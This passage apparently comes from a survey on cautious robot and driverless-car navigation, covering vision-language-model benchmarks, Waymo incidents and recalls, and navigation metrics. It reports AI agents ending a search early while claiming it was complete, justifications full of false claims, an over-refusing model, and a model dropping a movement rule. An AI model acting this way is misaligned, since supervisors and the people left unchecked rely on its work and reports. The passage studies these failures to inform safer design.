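When the map is an image, the software has to paint unseen areas in some colour, and the model may take that colour to mean something. *3DGSNav* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that searches unfamiliar homes for a named object, such as a chair. The robot builds a 3D reconstruction of what it has seen out of many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. The software can use this reconstruction to draw the view from places where the robot has never stood, and it draws one view towards each promising part of the frontier. Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model, compares these views with an overhead map and chooses where to go.

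Parts of each view are blank because the robot hasn't observed them. When these areas were black or grey, the model took them for solid obstacles or invented explanations based on the lighting. Painting them purple made its interpretations more stable. The paper gives examples of the error but doesn't report how often it occurred.

The colour had turned an optimistic or neutral map into a pessimistic one, with no change to the planning rules. A model shown the hospital corridor in black might report a wall at the junction and send the robot by the long route every time. Like other needless detours, these would be hard to notice.

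Zheng and colleagues report that vision-language models remained somewhat cautious even with purple. The models still preferred areas with even a weak clue to the target over unexplored areas. They also had trouble telling from the overhead map whether a frontier led somewhere new.

### Rooms that never appear

A model given a list of rooms and objects has no patch of colour to misread, but it also has less sign that anything is missing. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (La Malfa, Alon and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do in this case. Its benchmark, EMRD, puts a vision-language model in charge of a robot in a simulated building during an evacuation alarm. The model's instructions are to explore every room, check that nobody is left inside, and then choose the safest room for people to gather in.

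At each step, the model receives a camera image and the robot's position. It can turn, go to an object or doorway in view, or end the mission. It has ten actions per room. If the layout were known in advance, 40 to 65% of those actions would be enough to enter every room and look in all four directions. The prompt gives the number of rooms. In a trial without that number, agents counted re-entered rooms as new ones and could not determine when they had finished.

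The study covers 5,552 runs with 11 models in 16 homes, offices, clinics and schools, each with four to six rooms. In one version, a program keeps notes on rooms and objects for the model, which receives them with only the current image and its last three steps. In the other, the model receives no notes but can refer back to every earlier image and reply. Stopping early means ending the mission with rooms unvisited and more than a few actions left.

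| Model | Rooms entered, with notes | Rooms entered, with full history | Stopped early, with notes | Stopped early, with full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98% | 100% | 6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 95% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70% | 93% | 74% | 10% |
| Open-weight models, average | 52% | 57% | 51% | 48% |

This study's eight open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run, visited every room in only 4% of runs with notes. Qwen3-VL 235B stopped early in 96% of runs, on average after using 37% of its actions. Mistral Small almost never stopped early and used nearly all its actions, but it entered only 41% of the rooms.

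The three closed-weight models, which are available only through their developers' services, did much better. Gemini 4 Argon almost solved this part of the task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol also entered most rooms when they had the full history, but when they had notes instead, they declared the mission over before visiting every room in about three-quarters of runs.

La Malfa and colleagues don't explain why the notes had this effect, but their figures suggest one cause. With notes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an average of 1.1 extra names per run to rooms it had already listed, and GPT-6 Sol gave 1.3. With the full history, both averages were near zero. The buildings have five rooms on average, so Claude entered about 3.7 of them with notes. Adding the 1.1 duplicates gives 4.8, and the sum for GPT-6 Sol (3.5 + 1.3) is also 4.8. Both models may have stopped because their lists seemed to contain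 the right number of rooms. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the same sum for Qwen3-VL 235B is only about 3.5.

The results probably understate what the closed models can do. To limit costs, the team turned off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol and set it to low for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini, the best explorer, was thus the only closed model that could reason before acting, so the results don't separate the effect of the setting from that of the model. Since the reasoning models did best in the text grids, the setting could matter a great deal.

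EMRD also never marks a place as unknown, so it doesn't show whether these newer models would route a robot through one. It shows a different error, in which the agent treats its record as complete. In an evacuation, the robot could leave someone behind in a room it never checked.

### Room names and explanations

Even in rooms the robot had entered, the models didn't always rely on the robot's observations. After each run with notes, La Malfa and colleagues asked the model to make its final choice again with two room names swapped in the list, so that the living room might now be labeled a bedroom. The objects, doorways and current image stayed the same. A model relying on the observations should have chosen the same physical room again.

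When the team swapped the room names, the open-weight models followed the name to the other room in 33% of cases and the closed models in 22%. When the team repeated the original prompt unchanged, the open-weight models switched to that room in 9% of cases and the closed models in 5%. The swap had no effect on Gemini 4 Argon, but GPT-6 Sol switched in 35% of cases after the swap, compared with 4% when the prompt was repeated. The swap also changed the names in the model's notes on its recent steps, so a model may have followed its own earlier reasoning as well as the label.

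For the hospital robot, room names are unverified map data. A room labelled "corridor" may have become a storage area since someone drew the plan. If the robot can give the label more weight than what its camera shows, new observations won't reliably correct an old map.

The models' explanations are also weak evidence that they checked a room. When the models had notes, 23% to 40% of the checkable claims in their justifications were false, depending on the model. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest share of false claims, although it explored and mapped best. A supervisor would do better to check the robot's recorded path and images than to rely on its account of them.

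### Admitting that it has not looked

A robot that stops early does less harm if it reports which rooms it missed. EMRD doesn't test this, because models only have to choose a room and give reasons. The closest test is AbstainEQA (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tests models with questions about homes and other indoor spaces they have viewed through a robot's camera. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, the paper that introduced it, opens with the example of a robot that has never been in the bathroom but tells a user the floor there is dry.

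The benchmark pairs 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer with 1,636 that it can answer. The table shows the share of the first group that each model declined.

| | Information unavailable | All five types of question |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 22.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 1.0% |

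The overall scores make the problem look worse for navigation than it is, because most question types involve other difficulties, such as what is on "the white cabinet" when there are several, or whether a painting is beautiful. The "information unavailable" column is closest to the hospital robot's situation, and the best model's score there was within 13 percentage points of the human score. Even this column includes questions about things the robot has seen but cannot measure, such as the exact area of a bedroom.

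One attempt to improve the scores added a detailed instruction about when to decline. For a robot that could explore before answering, this raised the share of unanswerable questions it declined from 27% to 99.5%. But the robot also declined nearly all the questions it could have answered, and its overall accuracy on whether to answer fell from 53% to 50%, which is what it would get by declining everything. The instruction changed the model's default from answering to refusing, without making it better at identifying the questions it had observed enough to answer.

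Further training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct refusals from 27% to 83%, but the model had learned to rely on certain words, such as "who", that tend to appear in unanswerable questions. It still scored 83% when the team replaced the images with random ones, and 86% with no images at all. Relying on words would not help with "Is the corridor clear?", which a robot should answer only if it has looked.

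Before passing on the model's answer, ordinary software could look up the corridor in the occupancy grid and check whether the cells hold any observations and how old they are. The model would still have to work out which corridor the person meant.

### Letting the model decide or only propose

A language model can use information that a grid map leaves out. It can read a sign that warns of steps, or infer that a narrow space with a washing machine is unlikely to contain a sofa. The argument for letting it decide how to treat blank space is that, unlike a fixed rule, it can weigh such clues against the urgency of the task.

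The evidence supports using models to choose where to look. Zheng and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro's choices with random choices among the same frontiers. Searches succeeded 80% of the time with the model's choices and 50% with random ones on one set of buildings, 75% and 65% on a second, and 44% and 25% on a third. In every case the model chose only the destination, and a conventional planner worked out the path and drove the robot, so the comparison is not evidence for letting the model drive as well.

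The evidence on driving is less favourable. GPT-5 occasionally broke a movement rule in its prompt, and most of the open models moved into walls that were in view. If each of 40 moves down the corridor had an independent 1% chance of breaking a rule, about a third of trips would include at least one violation. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but a prompt cannot guarantee that they make none.

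The alternative is to let the model propose actions and have conventional software enforce the rule, using certified cells or a safety layer like those in earlier sections. A poor proposal then wastes time but doesn't send the robot onto floor it has not observed. Sandfuchs and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which the model interprets goals and ranks frontiers while conventional planners and controllers handle paths and safety. They also point out that language models use more energy than conventional planning, which is a reason to consult them only occasionally. Delay is another reason. The motors on Zheng and colleagues' four-legged robot had to hold a pose while the robot waited for the model's reply, which could overheat them and shut the robot down.

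The safety of this design depends on its map. The four-legged robot used Nav2, which by default treats unknown cells as free, so anyone who copies the design has to check those settings before relying on the planner for safety. The robot found its target in 25 of 36 trials, and its failures included collisions. Its depth camera also had trouble with glass and shiny surfaces, and a planner cannot steer around obstacles that the sensors don't detect.

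A safety filter can veto a dangerous move, but it cannot correct too much caution by making a model enter a room it has wrongly skipped. To do that, the software needs to keep its own list of frontiers and refuse to end the search while the robot can still safely reach one of them. Matching rooms by position instead of by the names the model gives them would also keep duplicates from filling the list. None of these studies tests such a check, but it would directly address the early stopping in EMRD.

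On this evidence, the strongest arrangement gives the model more freedom to add caution than to remove it. If it reads a sign about steps, it can mark the corridor as closed. If it believes the corridor is clear, it can send the robot to look, but the cells stay unknown until a sensor has covered them. A model that mistakes black pixels for a wall can also close an open corridor, so its closures should expire or go to a person for review. When the fire door is shut and the rule forbids the only remaining route, the model must propose a way to get more evidence or call someone who can decide, rather than drop the rule as GPT-5 usually did on Map 2.

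## Stopping, reporting and asking a person

A hospital robot has to stop and alert someone when it has no permitted route left and moving would not give it a better view. It must first detect that it has reached a place or situation that its makers did not design or map it for. It then picks a fallback, such as turning back or pulling over, and follows it until it reaches a safe place. It reports the location and resumes the trip once the problem has cleared or a person has found a way around it.

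A failure at one step can spoil the rest. A robot that doesn't detect a closure drives into it, and one that detects it but stops in a doorway blocks the beds being moved behind it. If a robot stops out of the way but reports nothing, the dose stays undelivered and the next robot repeats the wasted trip. Much of the public evidence on such failures comes from robotaxis in the US, because people on the road film them and regulators collect reports.

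### The edge of the domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of places and conditions in which its makers designed it to drive itself. California's legal definition includes the area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. Manufacturers must declare the domain when they apply for a permit, and they need approval before they expand the area it covers, according to the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026).

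The *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, covers freeways, city streets and rural roads, at all speed limits and all hours, in all rain and fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo can narrow these limits for some or all of its cars at any time, for example in certain weather or around certain road features.

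A flooded street in a rainstorm or a freeway with one lane closed is not clearly outside the declared domain, so either the car's sensors have to detect the problem or staff have to tighten the domain's limits before the car gets there.

Waymo designs its cars to be able to reach a minimal risk condition when they meet conditions outside their current limits. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses this term for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A backup trajectory provides part of this by letting a robot stop in known-free space, but on a road that space can still be a bad place to stop.

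The legal scholar Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the term needs a minimum standard for what counts. Smith applies this to a car waiting for remote assistance, in which people at a distance answer the car's questions or approve its proposed action. If the car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits, it belongs at level 4, where the system handles its own fallback. If it just pauses in a live lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, where the system depends on a person to take over.

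According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafters of new United Nations rules now use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is probably a better name because stopping reduces some risks but creates others.

### What the rules require

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026). A parallel draft for countries that use a different treaty includes similar duties to define the operating domain, monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for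 Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The regulation needs more than the forum's vote to come into force. The United Nations notified governments of it on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The earliest adoption date is therefore the end of January 2027.

The reporting duty may have a gap. In a comment on the draft, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out that a manufacturer had to report a car that failed to reach the risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place. Under that wording, a car that stopped across a junction would comply with the rules, and its manufacturer would not have to report it.

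The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the system to detect the limits of its operating domain and bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when it cannot continue. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties each authorisation to particular locations and circumstances, and holds the vehicle to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. In the US, states such as California issue permits, while the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), oversees recalls of defective systems.

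Factories and warehouses prepare the place for the machine. ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, has an annex on how to prepare the zones where they work. TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the standard distinguishes restricted, hazard and confined zones and ties a truck's speed to the zone. The classification also depends on whether the truck's system for detecting people is active. According to ANSI, the 2020 edition gives no requirements for the extra hazards of public zones and refers to a separate standard, ISO 13482, instead. A hospital corridor full of visitors seems much closer to a public zone than a warehouse aisle does.

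### When a robot should ask

Many doubtful cases arise inside a robot's domain, where a rule that it must stop at the edge doesn't help. The robot will sometimes guess wrong if it never asks a person about these cases, but asking about all of them requires a full-time helper.

KnowNo, which Allen Ren, Anushri Dixit and colleagues presented in 2023, sets the point at which a robot asks by conformal prediction. Their example is a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. It works in four steps:

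1. A language model proposes several possible actions, and the software adds an option for "none of these".
2. The model gives each option a score.
3. The software keeps every option whose score is above a threshold, which the team has calibrated on example scenes with known right answers.
4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If more than one is left, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the hospital robot scores "enter slowly" at 0.46, "wait here" at 0.31 and "take the long route" at 0.18. With a threshold of 0.25, two options remain, so the robot asks a person. With a threshold of 0.4, only "enter slowly" remains, so it enters without asking. A higher target success rate requires a lower threshold, so the robot asks more often.

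In tests with simulated and real robot arms, KnowNo met its target success rates with 10 to 24% less human help than the comparison methods. The guarantee assumes that new scenes resemble the calibration scenes and that the person always chooses correctly. The method does not account for how busy that person is.

*Introspective Planning*, a 2024 successor by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, aims to reduce needless questions by first retrieving explanations of similar cases for the model to reason from. Ren's group took a different direction in *Explore until Confident*, where a robot answers questions about a building and uses calibrated confidence to decide when it has looked around enough. Exploring suits the blank corridor better than asking a person, because a technician on the phone sees the same camera image as the robot and can't see behind the linen trolley either.

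Asking makes most sense when the person knows something the robot cannot find out, such as whether a set of steps has a gate, or can permit something the robot isn't allowed to decide alone. One robot's request for permission takes little work to answer, but in December 2025 a whole fleet made such requests.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases the car also asks remote assistance to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

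In a filing to the state utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Signals were dark from about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests began to rise well above normal, and at about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

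The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that period, nearly two for each car and at least 53 hours in total. The filing doesn't give the length of the stops, although the commission's judge had asked for it. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so staff or others had to move a car in fewer than 64 cases. Emergency workers moved two of the cars. Waymo points out that not all the stops were at dark signals, and that ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour caused some of them.

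Waymo says it added the checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and that they worked in smaller power cuts. In the filing, it concludes that the event raises no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address.

Smith takes the episode more seriously. Before he had Waymo's account, he suggested three explanations: a loss of wireless contact, cars that rejected the assistants' advice, or a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo's description of a backlog best fits the third, but it doesn't show whether the sorting was at fault or there were too few assistants. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering the oldest request first may not help then, because the car that gets the answer is stuck behind one that is still waiting.

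In this failure, Waymo's cars had a suitable rule for crossing the junctions but sometimes waited for permission to apply it. The failure had little to do with maps or perception, since the map was right about the junctions and Waymo reports that its cars recognised the dark signals in the vast majority of cases.

### Why help runs out

A car with its own assistant never has to queue, however often it asks for help, but cars that share assistants may have to wait. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants and each answer takes one minute. (These figures are invented, except for the rough size of the fleet.) Together, the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute.

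If each car drives for an hour between requests, about 13 requests arrive per minute. The assistants are busy two-thirds of the time, and a car waits less than a second on average for one to be free. If a power cut makes each car ask after every 20 minutes of driving, 40 requests arrive per minute at first. That is twice what the assistants can handle, and within ten minutes more than 150 cars are standing still.

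The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car cannot send another request. At that point 20 cars set off each minute and each drives for 20 minutes, so 400 are moving. The other 400 are stopped, with 20 getting help from an assistant and 380 in the queue, which takes 19 minutes to clear.

| Driving time between requests | Average wait for an assistant | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
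| 60 minutes | Under 1 second | 13 |
| 30 minutes | 9 minutes | 200 |
| 20 minutes | 19 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 29 minutes | 600 |

The cars ask only twice as often in the second row as in the first, but the wait rises from nothing to nine minutes. A company tracking its average wait would get almost no warning of this rise. That may be why Waymo's cars coped for hours before the trouble at 5 pm, though the company hasn't published how many requests the cars made or how many assistants it had.

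Staffing for average demand works when the cars' difficulties are unrelated, because while one car asks about a double-parked van, the other 799 are driving. But a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update makes many cars ask the same question at once. The real situation is also worse than the table shows, because each stopped car can block others, which then ask for help too.

With 40 assistants, or answers that took half a minute, the queue in the second row would disappear. But a company that employed 40 assistants would be paying for people who are idle on almost all other days. It is cheaper to keep the cars from sending the same question hundreds of times. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars the reason the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests. It has also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can act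 sooner.

When cars ask fewer questions, people also make fewer checks. In the December power cut, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, so those junctions were not four-way stops. The marking should change only what the car assumes about the lights.

The car also needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers. If the mobile network had failed along with the power, as Smith imagines, having more assistants would not have helped. A car might wait 30 seconds for an answer, then turn off the main road and park if it can do so without crossing the junction. The hospital robot could return to a lay-by near the pharmacy after two minutes without an answer and call a different person.

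### Entering when the car should have stopped

The opposite error led to two federal recalls of Waymo cars in 2026. Both concerned software and operating limits. Waymo owns all the cars, so no customer had to bring one in.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit in San Antonio (Transport Topics, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which includes Waymo's chronology, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because on faster roads they might slow for such water without stopping.

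Waymo changed its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This interim remedy made cars less likely to encounter floodwater but didn't change how they responded to it. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

The second recall concerned construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars driving past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority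 to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistance more ways to help a car that has entered one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

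On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all the lanes. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways from 11 November.

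California's DMV banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from state freeways because of "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo replied that the encounters with construction zones on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It also paused driverless freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

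### Missing from the map, or visible and misread

It would be easy to file all these events under out-of-date maps, but the maps explain only part of them.

| Event | What a map could have shown | What was there to detect | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, April | The planned closures | Closure signs | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| San Antonio, April | At most, that the road can flood | Water | The car detected it but did not stop |
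| Bay Area, May | The closure, if Waymo knew of it | Cones | The cars missed the zone or put other hazards first |
| Burlingame, November | The closure, if Waymo knew of it | Not described publicly | Not explained publicly |

In Phoenix, the cars could have avoided the closed ramps either by having the planned closures on their maps or by reading the signs. In San Antonio, the car had already detected the water and then chose the wrong response, so none of the methods for marking unknown cells would have prevented the mistake. A better map would have helped only by keeping the car off that road altogether.

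The Bay Area cars faced a harder problem because avoiding one hazard can mean driving into another. Where people are working on foot, it again seems safer to give the planner a rule than a penalty, and to let it break that rule only when it can't otherwise avoid a crash.

The November events show that a recall is little evidence that cars will handle the next closure correctly. Waymo had updated every car more than four months earlier. The remedy clearly didn't cover everything, but it is too early to say that it failed, because it is not public whether the cars at Burlingame repeated the old fault or had a new one.

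### Floods in November

By November the same company's cars were also making the opposite error around water. On the morning of 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a car that stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city reported spending an hour and a half in a Waymo that pulled over more than ten times. He could no longer reach support, and guessed that too many people were calling at once.

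Waymo paused the service at about 11 am. It had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the following week, with more storms approaching, Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco from 4 am on 23 November.

Stopping on Oak Street in front of moving water of unknown depth was a reasonable first response, and a human driver might well have done the same. The problem was that the car stayed there. A driver who decides not to cross backs up or pulls to the side, which clears the lane for others. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that Waymo overcorrected after the April recall. The recall dealt with faster roads, whereas Oak Street is a city street, and the recall's interim remedy changed where cars went, not how they reacted to water.

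The early pause on 23 November avoided both errors but stopped the whole service, and passengers who switched to other cars would still have been on the flooded roads. That is a sensible trade for a day or two of exceptional weather, but pausing by default on ordinary wet mornings would be very disruptive.

### Freezing, and where it is dangerous to stand

Robots can also stop because they are too uncertain about how people nearby will move. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in 2010. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person may go, and the range of possible positions widens the further ahead it predicts. In a dense enough crowd, these ranges cover all the space in front of the robot. The planner then rates every path as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours.

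Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of people's movements are not enough to get a robot through a crowd. Even a robot that knew exactly where each person would walk in its absence might find no gap wide enough for it. People get through crowds because others make a little room for them and expect the same in return. A planner that treats people as obstacles that never react cannot represent this cooperation.

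They proposed predicting the robot's and the people's paths together, including how each adjusts to the others. Trautman and colleagues later tested this method in a busy university cafeteria over 488 runs. At about one person per square metre, the robot did about as well as a human driving it by remote control, while a planner that didn't model this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing in place is evidently not always safe, since people have to squeeze past the robot.

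This conflicts with worst-case reasoning, which assumes that people won't get out of the robot's way. A reasonable compromise is to let the robot choose which route to try based partly on the cooperation it expects, but still require it to be able to stop before any contact. At walking pace the robot needs little room to stop, so it can edge forward and see whether people respond.

At higher speeds, stopping can itself be a hazard. A driver travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph), who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 114 m to stop. If a robotaxi follows the stopping rule and halts in a freeway lane just beyond a bend where drivers can see only 80 m ahead, that driver will hit it unless they can change lane.

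Moving to a better place can be worse than staying put. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car from another company, Cruise, hit a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over out of traffic. The software had misread the collision and didn't register that she was under the car. Leaving the lane is usually a good fallback, but only after a check that the car can move without hurting anyone.

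A robot should therefore plan where to stop as carefully as it plans its route. As it drives, a car can keep track of the nearest shoulder, side street or car park, so that it already has somewhere to go when a doubt arises. A drone does something similar when it stores a backup trajectory. The hospital robot could keep track of alcoves, and avoid stopping near fire doors or operating theatre doors.

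### Passing a warning to the fleet

When a robot reports a blocked corridor, the report helps the other robots more than the one that sent it. The report needs the location, the time, what the robot detected and an expiry time. A server adds the blockage to the shared map, much as staff would draw a keepout zone, and the other robots' planners route around it.

The first report can be wrong, as the earlier arithmetic on rare map changes showed, so the evidence a fleet should require depends on what would happen if it acted on a false report. Suppose a robot falsely reports the 40 m corridor as closed after staff have mapped and opened it. If robots make 20 trips an hour and each detour adds 1.1 minutes, a false closure that lasts two hours adds 44 minutes of robot travel. That delay is small enough that the fleet can close a route based on one robot's report. A report that a closed place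 is open again can send every robot into it, so the fleet should require a new observation from a safe distance or a person's approval before reopening it.

With driverless cars, how quickly they report also matters. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. If they were several minutes apart, a warning from the first could have kept the others out, but the public accounts don't give the times. The first car would also have had to detect that it was in the wrong place. Cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake without any of them sending a warning. Reports from road crews and police are valuable because they don't depend on that software.

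Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter. Sierra Daily News reports that cars already inside must leave, and that a company whose cars break the rule may have its permit restricted or suspended. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area for as long as the official specifies.

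Such a zone would probably have helped in the power cut by keeping more cars from driving into the dark district. It would have done much less for the cars already waiting at junctions there, because a car that won't cross a junction without an answer can't follow an order to leave.

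## How cautious navigation is tested

Depending on what the testers measure, a robot that always enters an unmapped corridor can score higher or lower than one that never does. Most tests combine several of the following measures.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Share of runs that reach the goal | Contact on the way, and cases where refusing was right |
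| Collisions | Runs, steps or separate events with contact | How hard the contact was, and how much caution it took to avoid more |
| Near misses | Moments within a set distance or time of contact | Hazards that no sensor detected; narrow doorways also inflate the count |
| Time | Duration of the trip | Failed runs, if the average leaves them out |
| Path length | Distance travelled | Time spent waiting or looking |
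| Scans used | Sensor readings taken | The time each takes, and errors that all of them share |
| Needless stops | Stops where the way was in fact clear | Most of them, unless someone checks the place afterwards |
| Requests for help | Questions per trip | How long people take to answer, and whether many robots ask at once |
| Calibration | Whether a fifth of the cells given a 20% chance of an obstacle contain one | Whether the model can tell safe places from dangerous ones |

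Averages over successful runs can make an unsafe planner look better than it is. In the simulations by Korchi and Waga, routes averaged 25.7 m with plain A\* and 27.5 m with their sequential gate. These averages exclude the 12% of missions in which A\* crashed.

A well-calibrated model can still be of little use. A model that gives every corridor the average chance of hidden steps is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the robot avoid the corridors that have them. Testers also need to check whether the model gives higher probabilities to the dangerous places, especially along the robot's route.

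Some measures are more informative in pairs. La Malfa and colleagues compare the share of rooms a robot entered with the share of its available steps it used. If the robot entered few rooms, a low share of steps means that it stopped early, and a high share means that it wasted its movements.

### The bias in success weighted by path length

Tests of robots that follow spoken or written directions often report success weighted by path length (SPL), which Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2018. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VLN-NF*, give the formula in this form:

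SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

N is the number of runs. For run i, Sᵢ is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the distance the robot travelled. Under this measure, a robot that finds the goal by wandering round the whole building does not get a full score.

In the hospital, the shortest route is the 40 m corridor. A robot that always takes it and crashes in one run in ten has an SPL of 0.9 × 40/40 = 0.9. A robot that always takes the mapped 100 m route and never crashes has an SPL of 40/100 = 0.4. The first robot would score lower only if it crashed in more than 60% of runs. Over ten trips, the first robot crashes once and saves 540 m of driving, which is ten minutes at the hospital robot's usual speed.

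The bias arises because l comes from a complete map, which the robot doesn't have. If l were the length of the shortest route through space the robot knew at the start to be free, it would be 100 m. The detour would then score 1 and the shortcut 0.9. However, a robot that looked into the corridor, found it clear and drove through would also score 1, so it would get no credit for the time it saved. Reporting crashes and travel time separately is simpler.

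### Contact inside successful runs

Many tests don't count a crash as a failure. On R2R-CE, a standard set of written route instructions for 3D scans of real buildings, a run succeeds if the agent stops within 3 m of the goal, even if it hit something on the way. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) introduced VLN-SAFE, a benchmark that adds collision tracking to this test. They ran six published agents through 1,839 instructions and recorded contact whenever the simulator cut short a forward step at the edge of the walkable floor.

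Between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact, depending on the agent. OmniNav had the highest success rate, 67.5%, and the highest share of successes with contact.

The simulator normally lets an agent slide along a wall it walks into. When Pham and colleagues turned sliding off, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points, and OmniNav's dropped to 31.4%. Only three of the papers they surveyed stated whether sliding was on. Some software infers a collision when the agent fails to move, but a sliding agent still moves, so this method missed contact in 78 to 88% of the runs where it occurred.

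VLN-SAFE doesn't measure harm. It records no force or speed, so brushing a sofa counts the same as hitting a glass door. Nothing in its buildings moves, either.

Newer agents reach the goal much more often. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, gave general-purpose models a camera image and four basic actions on 100 R2R-CE runs. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 83% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 88% with optional mapping and route tools. A human tester scored 94%. The main results don't include collision data, and the agents received no signal when they hit something, so it is unclear how many of these successes were free of collisions.

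### Comparing planners along a curve

Most planners have a setting that trades time for safety, such as the number of scans, the margin around obstacles or the assumed speed of hidden people. If researchers report only one result per planner, readers can't tell a better method from a more cautious setting.

In Korchi and Waga's first test, the probability limit was much safer than a fixed number of scans for the same amount of sensing. The two-scan rule led to fewer collisions (in 1.23% of missions against 2.78%), but it used about twice as many scans (108 against 55). A robot that took two scans per position on one mission in twelve and one scan on all the others would also average 55 scans, but it would collide in about 8% of missions.

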